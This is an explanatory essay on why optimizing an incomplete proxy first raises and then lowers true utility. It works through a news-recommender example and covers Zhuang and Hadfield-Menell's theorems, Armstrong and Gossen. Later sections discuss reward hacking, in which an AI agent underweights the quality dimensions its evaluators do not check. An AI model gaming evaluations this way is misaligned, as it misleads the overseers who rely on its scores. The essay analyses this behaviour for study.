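# Why pushing an incomplete proxy first raises and then lowers true utility: strict concavity and the turning point

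## What does it mean to optimize a proxy that leaves something out?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people target in place of something they care about but find harder to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth lists some familiar examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each proxy is related to the value it stands in for but leaves much of it out. Economists know the resulting problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Machine-learning researchers encounter the same problem when they train a system on a simplified reward and get behavior that nobody wanted.

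Optimizing an incomplete proxy often raises true utility at first and then lowers it. One explanation is that optimization reduces whatever the proxy leaves out, and as that becomes scarcer, each further loss does more harm. Testing this explanation requires a few terms from economics and a case simple enough to calculate.

### A feed with a hundred places

Suppose a news app uses a recommender, a program that selects articles, to fill a feed of 100 places each day. Readers want articles they feel like clicking on, and they also want some diversity, a spread of subjects and viewpoints. Both are *attributes*, which are features of the world that people value, whether or not anyone can measure them. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the recommender picks x of the 100 articles for clicks and the remaining y for diversity.

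*True utility* is a function of all the attributes that measures how good a state of the world is, here how good the feed is for its readers. The app's designers probably could not write this function down, and they have the recommender optimize a count of clicks instead. This count is the *proxy*. It rises with x and does not depend on y, so x is the *proxy attribute* and y is the *omitted attribute*.

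The 100 places are a *budget*, a limited resource that the attributes share. Feeds that fill all 100 places make up the *frontier*. Empty places are *slack*. While a feed has slack, the recommender can add a clickable article without dropping a diverse one. On the frontier, adding one place to x takes one from y.

*Optimization pressure* means how far the optimizer has moved the world toward the highest attainable proxy score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures a general version of this with a single number, k. At k = 0 the world stays as it was. Raising k never lowers the expected proxy score, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability gathers on states that score close to the maximum. In a recommender, pressure rises as prediction improves. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix,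 estimates that engagement would fall by 4% if the company went back to matrix factorization (an older method that predicts tastes from patterns across users), by 12% if it recommended whatever is popular, and by 16% if it recommended at random. By these estimates, each step from random recommendations to popular ones, then to matrix factorization and the current system, puts more pressure on the same proxy, engagement.

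People usually optimize an incomplete proxy because it is readily available and a measure of the rest is not. Ziv Epstein, who led a study of the social network X, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms rely on engagement because it "is easy to measure". In that study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 personal values, using a standard scale. They also scored the posts in two of each user's feeds, the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow and the "For You" feed that the algorithm assembles. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them.

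This is good evidence that a large platform optimizes something other than what its users say they value. It is weaker evidence about optimization pressure, because comparing two existing feeds cannot show whether optimizing the same engagement signal less strongly would have served those users well. Engagement on X is also a slightly different kind of proxy from the click counter in the news app. It is mostly a sign of what people value, and a poor one when they reply in anger, so Neth would call it a correlated proxy. The click counter is what Neth calls a subset proxy, because clickable articles are part of what readers want and the counter omits the rest.

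A company can measure an attribute and still leave it out of the proxy it optimizes. The Netflix study measures engagement and also calculates the diversity of what people watch, using two standard indices of concentration, but it describes engagement as the measure most relevant to the platform.

### What one more unit is worth

*Marginal utility* is the change in true utility from one more small unit of an attribute. In a feed with no diversity at all, the first few unfamiliar subjects make a large difference to a reader. When eighty articles already do that job, an eighty-first adds little. The square root is about the simplest function that behaves in this way:

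| Amount of the attribute | Utility (square root) | Gain from the last 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.85 |
| 60 | 7.75 | 1.42 |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.06 |

The gains shrink steadily down the right-hand column. A function with this shape is *strictly concave*, meaning that between any two of its points it lies above the straight line joining them. Halfway between the first row and the last, at 50, that line is at 5, while the square root is about 7.07.

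Utility is *linear* when the bend is absent. Suppose that each unit is worth 0.1, however many units there already are:

| Amount of the attribute | Utility (0.1 per unit) | Gain from the last 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 80 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 |

Both tables begin at 0 and end at 10, so the linear column is the straight line beneath the square-root curve. With several attributes, a linear utility is a weighted sum in which each attribute has a fixed weight, equal to the value of one unit of that attribute at any level.

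Every gain in both tables is positive. Marginal utility diminishes but stays above zero, and a reader with 99 clickable articles still gains a little from the hundredth. So if filling the feed with clickable articles makes it worse, the loss must come from the articles they replaced.

From here on, the example is a recommender with 100 places to share out, so x + y = 100. True utility is √x + √y, and the proxy is x alone. Economists call a utility of this form *additively separable* because it is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute. The feed starts at x = 20 and y = 80, with plenty of diversity but rather few things that people want to click on. True utility at the start is 4.47 + 8.94, or about 13.42. The example uses square roots because they are strictly concave and the arithmetic is easy to check, not because they were measured from readers' tastes.

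### The general model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) pose the question formally in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper for the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Their model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the human cares about. True utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.

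A constraint function C measures how much a state takes up, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound, b_i.

The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world along a continuous path of feasible states and eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close to its highest attainable value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot behaves, so it may take a roundabout route or waste resources. In the news app, L is 2, J is 1, C is x + y − 100, and both lower bounds are zero.

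Their own illustration is also a recommender, with four attributes: advertising revenue (from clicks or watch-time), engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on a screen. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. As the robot optimizes, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the eventual loss appears whichever two attributes the proxy contains. The calculation uses invented functions, so it is not evidence about any actual platform, but it does produce the rise and fall that needs explaining. It does so even though the utility is linear, because the curvature in this example comes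 from the constraint.

Their first result concerns where such a process comes to rest.

**Theorem 1.** Let the proxy be continuous and strictly increasing in each of its J < L attributes. If the robot's path converges to a state, then every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

When the path reaches the proxy's highest value, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, and using that resource on a proxy attribute would raise the proxy further.

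In the news app, optimization doesn't stop at a feed with x = 90 and y = 10, because x = 91 and y = 9 scores higher. It continues until x = 100 and y = 0, when there is no y left to convert into x. This happens however much readers value diversity, because the recommender's objective doesn't include how much they value it.

Stuart Russell had made the point informally some years before, writing that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others "to extreme values". Theorem 1 gives a demanding condition under which this always happens. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer fairly complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a quick reader could miss this. Because C rises with every attribute, each unit of diversity takes up resource that the recommender could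 spend on clicks. But if a dull, uniform feed drove readers away, a little diversity would bring in clicks of its own. Cutting the last diverse articles would then lower the proxy, so the recommender would keep them. Theorem 1 applies to attributes that compete with the proxy even at their lowest levels.

### Why this is not yet a proof of harm

The theorem shows that everything the proxy ignores goes to its minimum, but not that this outcome is bad, because true utility appears nowhere in the proof. Neth points out that the argument needs only the proxy to be strictly increasing, and that the theorem therefore "does not yet characterize proxy failure", the term for cases in which maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the final state "may not even be suboptimal".

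Neth's examples show that optimizing an incomplete proxy can either raise or lower true utility. In one, two attributes share a budget of 5 units, and a unit of the proxy attribute is worth twice as much as a unit of the omitted one. The optimizer drives the omitted attribute to zero, as Theorem 1 requires, and this is the best feasible state. In another example, true utility is x + y, but the constraint is curved: 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20, and neither attribute can fall below zero. An optimizer that maximizes x ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true utility of 4.25. This same end state is a loss if the world began at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true utility of 6, but a small gain if it began at x = 2 and y = 2, where there was a lot of slack and true utility was 4.

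The theorem also concerns only the end of the process, and a state with almost as high a proxy value can be far better for people. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies a simplified recommender and finds that users lose a lot of utility under the policy that maximizes engagement. Another policy recovers nearly all of that utility with a tiny loss of engagement. The paper's model differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, so the size of the effect does not carry over, but the result is a reason to care about how far the optimizer goes as well as where it would stop.

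Whether and when optimizing the proxy causes harm depends on the shapes of true utility and the constraint, where the world starts, and how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers the extreme case, in which the loss can be arbitrarily large. In the news app, the recommender ends with 100 clickable articles and no diversity, and true utility falls from 13.42 at the start to 10. Theorem 1 determines the composition of that final feed, but the way true utility changes between x = 20 and x = 100, including the overall drop, comes from the square roots in the utility function.

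## Why does pushing the proxy first raise true utility and then lower it?

Suppose the news app's recommender replaces one of its 80 diverse articles with a twenty-first clickable one. If utility is the sum of the square roots of the two counts, readers gain √21 − √20, or about 0.110, and lose √80 − √79, or about 0.056, so the swap improves the feed by about 0.054. The recommender makes the swap because it raises the click count. It makes the same swap for the same reason when the feed holds 99 clickable articles and one diverse one, although readers then gain only about 0.05 and lose 1.

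### The exchange, place by place

Let f(x) be the utility that readers get from x clickable articles and g(y) the utility that they get from y diverse ones, so that true utility is U = f(x) + g(y). With a budget of B places, y = B − x on the frontier, so moving a small amount from y to x changes true utility at the rate

f′(x) − g′(y)

where f′ and g′, the slopes of f and g, are the marginal utilities of the two attributes. The rate is positive as long as one more clickable article is worth more than the diverse article it replaces, and negative once it is worth less.

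Because f is strictly concave, f′ falls as x grows. Because g is strictly concave as well, and y is shrinking, g′ rises. The subtraction starts from an ever smaller number and takes away an ever larger one, so its result falls with each place moved. A quantity that only falls can change sign at most once, and then only from plus to minus. True utility can therefore climb and then decline, but it cannot decline and then recover. (If both marginal utilities were constant, the rate would be constant too, and true utility would move in one direction throughout.)

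In the running example, the marginal utility of an attribute is one divided by twice its square root. The table follows the feed from its starting point to the end, with rates calculated before rounding:

| Clickable (x) | Diverse (y) | Marginal utility of x | Marginal utility of y | Rate of change | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.112 | 0.056 | +0.056 | 13.42 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.091 | 0.060 | +0.032 | 13.84 |
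| 50 | 50 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.060 | 0.091 | −0.032 | 13.84 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.056 | 0.112 | −0.056 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.158 | −0.105 | 12.65 |
| 95 | 5 | 0.051 | 0.224 | −0.172 | 11.98 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.500 | −0.450 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.050 | no limit | no limit | 10.00 |

The turning point is at 50 clickable and 50 diverse places. Moving the first 30 places adds 2.60 to the clickable side and subtracts 1.87 from the diverse side, for a net gain of 0.73. Because the example treats the two attributes alike, moving the next 30 adds 1.87 and subtracts 2.60, which returns true utility to its starting value at x = 80. Moving the last 20 adds only 1.06 and subtracts 4.47.

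Beyond the turning point, each swap lowers utility by more than the last, mostly because of the omitted attribute, diversity. Between x = 50 and x = 99, the marginal utility of a clickable article falls only from 0.071 to 0.050, while that of a diverse article rises sevenfold because so few are left. The last swap lowers utility by 0.95, about twice what the rate at x = 99 would suggest, because the marginal utility of diversity grows without limit as the number of diverse articles approaches zero.

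William Stanley Jevons described this pattern of loss in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He divided a person's daily food into ten equal parts and imagined taking them away one at a time. The person hardly misses the first part, clearly feels the lack of the second, and suffers real injury from the loss of the third. Each further loss does more harm, up to the verge of starvation. Removing diverse articles from a feed also does more harm each time, but each removal makes room for a clickable article. At first, the clickable article adds more true utility than the loss of the diverse one takes away.

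The proxy, the click count, rises by one for each place moved throughout. The swap at x = 50 adds one click, just like the swap before it, so a designer who watched only the clicks would see steady progress from 20 to 100.

### When there is no rise, or no fall

The argument so far shows that true utility turns at most once. Whether it turns at all depends on the two ends of the path, which runs from the starting amounts, x₀ and y₀, to x = B and y = 0.

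| At the start | At the end | Path of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| One more x is worth more than one more y | x is still worth at least as much | Rises all the way |
| One more x is worth no more than one more y | y is worth more | Falls all the way |
| One more x is worth more than one more y | y is worth more | Rises, then falls |

x cannot be worth less than y at the start and more at the end, because the rate would have to increase along the way, and strict concavity rules that out. A rise followed by a fall requires both f′(x₀) > g′(y₀) and f′(B) < g′(0). If the marginal utilities change smoothly, the rate then passes through zero exactly once in between.

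If a feed starts with 70 clickable articles and 30 diverse ones, pushing the proxy lowers true utility from the first swap. Another clickable article adds 0.060 and the diverse article it replaces is worth 0.091, so the swap loses about 0.03. True utility falls from 13.84 to 13.42 at x = 80 and to 10 at x = 100. The readers, the recommender and the click counter are the same as before, and the only difference is that this feed starts past the turning point. A feed that starts at 50 and 50 would also get worse from the first swap, because that split already gives the highest true utility.

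Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if true utility rises with it in some neighborhood of the starting state, and points out that some proxies are not locally valid. In his example, a university department maximizes its publication count. Research success improves at first, but the department has limited time and eventually floods journals with variations of the same paper. On the account given here, the early improvement depends on the department having published too little at the start. If it were already publishing too many thin papers, its research would get worse from the first extra one.

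This may be part of why the rise is so familiar. People tend to set a target for something they think they are short of, such as clicks on a feed that nobody reads, and a scarce attribute has high marginal utility. But this is a guess about how people choose proxies, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

The opposite case, a rise with no fall, cannot occur with the square roots of the running example, because the first diverse article in an empty feed has unlimited marginal utility. It can occur if readers also find diverse articles elsewhere. Suppose they find 144 a day, so that the diversity term is √(144 + y). Even with no diverse articles left in the feed, adding one would raise true utility by only 0.042, less than the 0.050 that the hundredth clickable article adds. True utility then rises from 19.44 at the start to 22 at the end, and filling the feed with clickable articles is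 the best policy. If readers find only 60 diverse articles elsewhere, true utility again peaks and then falls, with the turning point at x = 80. Strict concavity holds in all of these versions, so diminishing marginal utility alone does not make the proxy harmful. The omitted attribute must also become scarce enough, before it runs out, for its marginal utility to exceed that of the attribute the proxy rewards.

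Jevons recognized such cases. In a time of scarcity, he wrote, barley might become so valuable as food that making alcohol from even the smallest quantity would be a waste, and people would stop doing it. During the siege of Paris, people ate a vast number of horses but kept some for transport, because the last few were worth more as horses than as meat.

### More than two attributes

People usually care about more than two things, and an optimizer may reduce several omitted attributes at once. Let s be the list of starting amounts of each attribute, and let v be the list of changes in each attribute per step. In the running example, v is (1, −1), one place more for x and one less for y. If the world moves in a straight line, it is at s + tv after t steps, so true utility is a function of t alone.

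Its slope is the sum of the marginal utilities, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. Its second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes, is

vᵀHv

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The entry in row i and column j of H gives the change in the marginal utility of attribute i as attribute j grows. To calculate vᵀHv, multiply each entry by the changes in the two attributes it refers to, and add up the results. H is *negative definite* if this sum is negative for every direction v other than no movement at all. If that holds at every point of the path, the slope falls all the way along it, and true utility again has at most one peak.

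When U is additively separable, attributes don't interact, so the off-diagonal entries are zero and the sum contains only each attribute's own second derivative multiplied by the square of its change. These second derivatives are all negative, so any attribute that changes lowers the sum, whether it grows or shrinks. An attribute's marginal utility falls as it grows and rises as it shrinks. At the start of the running example, x contributes −0.0028 and y contributes −0.0003.

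Reducing the problem to one dimension is standard. The textbook appendix *Convex Functions* explains that a function of many variables is convex exactly when it is convex along every straight line through its domain, and the same test works for concave functions. Second derivatives are convenient for proving the result about slopes, but they aren't necessary. *The special case of convex functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, proves it by adding two inequalities. For a strictly concave U, extrapolating in a straight line from one state always overestimates true utility at any other state. This gives one inequality from an earlier point on the path to a later one, and another from the later point back to the earlier one. When the two are added, the utilities cancel, which shows that the slope is greater at the earlier point than at the later one.

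Suppose the feed has a third attribute z, the number of places for local news, and true utility is √x + √y + √z. The feed starts with 10 clickable articles, 60 diverse ones and 30 pieces of local news, for a true utility of 16.39. If the recommender takes two places from diversity for each one it takes from local news, the feed follows a straight path along which true utility rises to about 17.15 at x = 34 and then falls to 10 at x = 100. The best possible feed has 33⅓ places for each attribute and a true utility of 17.32, but the recommender never reaches it because it always keeps diversity at twice the level of local news.

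Straightness matters more than it may seem. Suppose the recommender removes all the local news before it touches the diverse articles:

| Clickable (x) | Diverse (y) | Local news (z) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 16.39 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 16.69 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

True utility rises, falls, rises a little and falls again, while the click count keeps rising. True utility has one peak along the straight path of each stage, but the change of direction between the two stages allows a second peak. At the bend, the recommender stops taking resources from local news, which has become very scarce, and starts taking them from diversity, which is still plentiful. For a while, the clicks gained are again worth more than what is given up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let their robot follow any continuous path, so their model allows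 curves like this one. A second peak cannot occur on the two-attribute frontier because there is only one attribute to take resources from. With more attributes, a first decline in true utility does not mean that every later increase in the proxy will lower it.

### An old rule for dividing a budget

At the turning point of the running example, one more clickable article and one more diverse article are worth the same, 0.071. Economists call this equality the equal-marginal rule, or Gossen's second law, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen, who published it in 1854. According to HET Website's profile *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, he held that someone with too little time for every pleasure should enjoy each of them in part, and stop at the point where the intensity of each "shall be the same for all pleasures".

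Jevons derived the equality of marginal utilities for a stock of a commodity with two uses. If a little more of the commodity would give greater satisfaction in one use than in the other, the owner could gain by moving some across, so an owner who is content with the division must have made the two marginal utilities equal. Diminishing marginal utility then guarantees that this division is a maximum, because moving some of the commodity in either direction would lose more utility than it gained.

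At the start, a clickable article is worth twice as much as a diverse one, so the recommender's swaps raise readers' true utility, and someone who knew it would make the same swaps. A person applying Gossen's rule would stop at 50 of each, where the marginal utilities are equal, but the recommender continues because it counts only clicks.

Gossen was dividing time, so an hour taken from one pleasure was an hour available for another. When attributes use up different amounts of the resource, we should equalize marginal utility per unit of resource. For a shopper, this is marginal utility divided by price. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this ratio *sensitivity*, an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal cost. They prove that if true utility is concave and the constraint is convex, a state with equal sensitivities and no slack in the constraint has the highest true utility available.

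Dividing an item's marginal utility by the number of places it takes up can change whether pushing a proxy helps at first. Suppose each clickable item is a video that takes up two places, and the feed starts with 20 videos and 60 diverse articles. One more video adds 0.112 to true utility and one more diverse article adds only 0.065, but the video displaces two articles. Per place, the video adds 0.056, which is less than the article's 0.065, so pushing the click count lowers true utility from the first swap. The best feed would have about 17 videos and 67 diverse articles.

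Theorem 3 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalizes the condition for an initial rise. Suppose the designer builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the starting state, and the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes frozen at their starting values. Then, within some neighborhood of the start, every state that the robot can reach efficiently and that improves the proxy also improves true utility. The gain from moving resources toward the more sensitive attributes grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from ignoring curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the gain is larger for short moves. How short they must be depends on the gap between the sensitivities and on how sharply utility and the constraint curve.

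The condition "efficiently" in that theorem means that the robot gives up omitted attributes only as much as it must to make room for proxy attributes. A recommender that removed ten diverse articles to add one clickable one, leaving nine places empty, would still raise the click count. But true utility would fall from 13.42 to 12.95, even though a clickable article was worth twice as much as a diverse one at the time. In the worst case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. The initial rise therefore depends on both a well-chosen proxy and a reasonably efficient optimizer.

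*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the equal-marginal rule to the training of AI systems. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators check. Extra effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns. The best division equalizes the marginal return to effort across all dimensions, each weighted by its importance to the designer. The agent also equalizes marginal returns, but with different weights. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, drives the agent's behavior. An unchecked dimension keeps only the fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight, while the evaluation adds weight to a checked dimension.

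Wang and Huang prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension than the best division would, and that it normally puts in less. If it did put in more, the equalized returns would require it to put more into every other dimension too, and the total would exceed the budget. The proof establishes the direction of the error for any λ above zero, but the error shrinks toward zero as λ does, and they treat λ as something to measure from the agent's behavior. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers intended, is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Wang and Huang acknowledge that the core result predates their application of it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

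The click-counting recommender corresponds to λ = 1, just outside the range that Wang and Huang allow. There the unchecked dimension has no weight and ends up with nothing, as in Theorem 1. Wang and Huang's proof compares the agent's final division of effort with the best one. It includes no starting point, so it cannot show whether true utility rose along the way. As in the news app, that depends on how much of the measured attribute there was at the start.

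## What happens when utility is linear?

Suppose that readers of the news app have linear utility, U = ax + by, where a is the value of one clickable article and b the value of one diverse article. On the frontier y = 100 − x, so

U = 100b + (a − b)x

which is a straight line in x. Every place that the recommender moves from diversity to clicks changes true utility by a − b, and the eightieth move changes it by exactly as much as the first. There is no turning point.

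If a clickable article is worth 0.6 and a diverse one 0.4, the starting feed of 20 clickable and 80 diverse articles has a true utility of 12 + 32 = 44. Each swap adds 0.2, so true utility reaches 60 after 80 swaps. If the weights are reversed, true utility starts at 8 + 48 = 56, falls by 0.2 with each swap, and ends at 40. If both weights are 0.5, true utility is 50 for every full feed.

The sensitivities are constant too, at 0.6 and 0.4, so moving places around can't make them equal, and the best feed is always an extreme one. When clickable articles have the larger weight, a recommender that counts only clicks ends at the feed with the highest true utility. The same is true of Neth's example with a budget of 5 units, wherever the lower bounds lie. When diverse articles have the larger weight, pushing the proxy lowers true utility from the start. Neth counts this immediate decline as proxy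 failure, but it isn't overoptimization in the sense used here, because no smaller amount of pressure would have raised true utility.

This makes a linear world easy to test, because a designer who measured the effect of one swap on readers would know the effect of all 80. In the running example, the first 30 swaps help, but a designer who therefore expected the remaining 50 to help too would be badly wrong.

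This assumes that the feed has no slack and that places trade one for one. When the constraint is curved, even linear utility can rise and then fall, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's four-attribute recommender. It also assumes a straight path. Suppose a clickable article is worth 0.4, a diverse one 0.5 and a piece of local news 0.3, and the feed starts with 10, 60 and 30 of them. If the recommender first replaces all the local news with clickable articles, true utility rises from 43 to 46, then falls to 40 as it replaces the diverse articles. If it instead replaces two diverse articles for each piece of local news, true utility falls steadily from 43 to 40.

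### Losing only the weight

Suppose utility is linear and each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 at its lowest possible level to 1 at its highest. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy then loses at most that attribute's weight, b, which is the difference in utility between its lowest and highest levels. Reducing the attribute from a starting level y to 0 lowers utility by b × y, which cannot exceed b because y is at most 1. Any gain on the proxy attribute offsets this loss.

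In the news app, the rescaled feed starts at x = 0.2 and y = 0.8. With weights of 0.6 for clicks and 0.4 for diversity, removing all diversity lowers readers' utility by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and filling the feed with clickable articles raises it by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, for a net gain of 0.16. With the weights reversed, readers lose 0.48 and gain 0.32, a net loss of 0.16. Even a recommender that removed diverse articles and left their places empty could not lower readers' utility by more than 0.48, as long as it didn't reduce the number of clickable articles.

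Any additively separable utility has this ceiling, linear or not, because losing one attribute leaves the value of the others intact. In the running example, diversity ranges from 0 to 100 articles and contributes at most √100 = 10, and reducing it from 80 articles to 0 lowers utility by 8.94. When utility is linear, the loss is also proportional to the number of articles removed. If the recommender removes 80 diverse articles, each batch of 20 accounts for a quarter of the loss. With square roots, the first 20 account for 13% of the loss on diversity and the last 20 for half of it. A designer who stops early therefore avoids a larger share of the harm when utility is curved than when it is linear.

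The ceiling depends on what the scale covers. The UK Government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide to ranking policy options by weighted sums, tells officials to score the worst option on each criterion 0 and the best 100. A criterion's weight then reflects how much the difference between those two options matters. In the guide's example, a family choosing a car cares a great deal about safety, but should give it a small weight if all the cars on its list are about equally safe.

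Such a weight can badly understate how much utility an optimizer might destroy. Suppose the app's designers had compared only feeds with between 70 and 90 diverse articles, each worth 0.6. Diversity would then have a weight of 20 × 0.6 = 12 and seem minor. But if a recommender cuts the number of diverse articles from 80 to zero, readers lose 48, four times the weight, because zero is outside the range the designers used to set it. The family would have the same problem if it dropped safety from its list and then asked an engineer to build the best car by the remaining criteria.

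Within the range, the weight of an omitted criterion limits how much can be lost but is a poor predictor of the actual loss. In the guide's example, which has four options and four criteria, option A wins with 85 points and option C comes second with 78.5. If the officials forget the heaviest criterion, which has half of the total weight, option A still wins and they lose no points. But if they forget a criterion with only 15% of the weight, option C wins and they lose 6.5 points. Most proxies would still lead to option A because it scores well on nearly every criterion.

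Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, tested such omissions on real decision models from energy planning, conservation and disaster management. They compared each full model with versions that kept only some of its objectives. The damage varied widely, depending mainly on how the attributes were correlated, which alternatives were available, and how unequal the weights were. These models are used to choose among predefined alternatives, where an option that is good in one respect may well be good in others. On the news app's frontier, however, clicks and diversity are perfectly opposed, the least favorable correlation possible.

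### A linear loss without a floor

The loss in the news app is limited because the number of diverse articles cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that y is the company's cash balance, that the company can borrow without limit, and that it spends one unit of cash on each extra click. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, true utility falls from 56 to 40 as the cash runs out, then keeps falling at the same rate of 0.2 per click, with no lower limit. At 600 clicks and a debt of 500, it is −60.

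Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives a condition under which every incomplete proxy leads to unlimited loss if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Linear utility with a straight budget never meets this condition, because some trade can continue forever without lowering true utility. The theorem therefore does not imply that every proxy is harmful in a linear world, where a proxy does unlimited good if it rewards the more valuable attribute and unlimited harm if it rewards the less valuable one.

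### When going to the extreme is the best policy

Armstrong (2019) argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* that extreme outcomes, often taken as a sign that optimization has gone wrong, can be exactly right when rewards are linear. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One of two rewards is the correct one. The left reward gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and the right reward gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The square between them gives nothing. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left reward and 49.9% to the right, and it never learns more.

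The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there, even though the probabilities on the two sides differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear feed, with turns in place of articles and probabilities in place of weights. Over 100 turns, staying on the left earns an expected 50.1. Staying left for half the time and then crossing once earns about 49.5. Moving back and forth earns only about 25, because the robot spends half its time in the middle.

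Armstrong also argues that even someone who cared only about the right square should accept this policy in advance. Suppose this person knows that the robot will favor the more probable reward, but thinks either reward is equally likely to be that one. The policy then gives an even chance of about 100 turns on the right square or none, an average of 50, while constant shuttling gives 25. In Armstrong's terms, the policy is better by both rewards *ex ante* (before the probabilities are known) and worse by one of them only *ex post* (afterwards).

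The agreement depends on linearity more than the comparison with shuttling suggests. A single crossing halfway guarantees this person about 49 turns, slightly below the gamble's average of 50. If the value of n turns were √n, the person would prefer the compromise in advance as well, because the guaranteed 49 turns would be worth 7, while an even chance of 100 turns or none would be worth 5 on average.

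### A very slight curve

Armstrong then makes each square's reward shrink slightly as the robot spends more time on it. After n turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. He calls the returns "almost linear" because the reward declines so slowly. With natural logarithms, it is still about 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. He also assumes that later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. Without that assumption there is no best policy, because the robot would have to spend infinitely many turns on one square and then infinitely many on the other.

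Under these rewards, the best policy visits both squares infinitely often, for any discount rate and any nonzero probabilities. As the robot stays on one square, the reward for another turn there approaches zero. The reward available on the other square stays the same, so moving there eventually becomes worthwhile.

But the robot can keep visiting both squares forever and still almost completely neglect one of them. Suppose we ignore the discounting and the turns lost in crossing, and the robot divides its time so that the next turn on either square has the same expected reward. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, it spends about 1,032 turns on the left for every 1,000 on the right. With 90% and 10%, it spends about 1.5 million turns on the left by the time it has spent two on the right. If the value of n turns were √n, the ratio at 90% and 10% would be a constant 81 to 1. The mild curve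 is enough to rule out staying on one square forever, but how much time the robot spends on the less probable reward depends on the exact shape of the curve.

Commenters on *When Goodharting is optimal* noticed this difficulty. One wrote that the exact shape of diminishing returns "might be quite hard to infer", and that assuming the wrong rate could cause somewhat milder versions of the problems that come from ignoring diminishing returns. Averaging over many possible shapes might not help, because those that diminish slowly would grow largest and dominate the average. Someone replied with a proposal to rescale the rewards. This would stop one shape from dominating the others, but it would not show which shape is right.

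### Why extremes look frightening

Armstrong concludes that people fear extreme optimization because their values are not linear. A universe with "twice as much friendship but no fun" is not equivalent to one with both, he writes, and a universe without humans or beings like them is a failure, "not just the zero of a linear scale". He adds that if two small changes cancel out, making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse.

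The news app shows the same pattern at a smaller scale. At 50 clickable and 50 diverse articles, swapping one more article lowers readers' utility by 0.0007. Making fifty such swaps lowers it by 4.14, nearly 6,000 times as much. If utility were linear with equal weights, neither one swap nor fifty would change it.

The gap can be much wider when there are many attributes. In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagined an agent with a budget of 1,000 and a proxy that counts only five of the 105 variables that people care about. The agent invests 200 in each of the five, which raises each to about 14, and ignores the other hundred. Those figures fit a rule in which each variable equals the square root of the amount invested in it. If so, the five variables add up to about 71, while dividing the budget evenly among all 105 would have given a total of 324. If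 each unit invested instead raised a variable by one unit, both totals would be 1,000, and ignoring a hundred variables would not have lowered the total.

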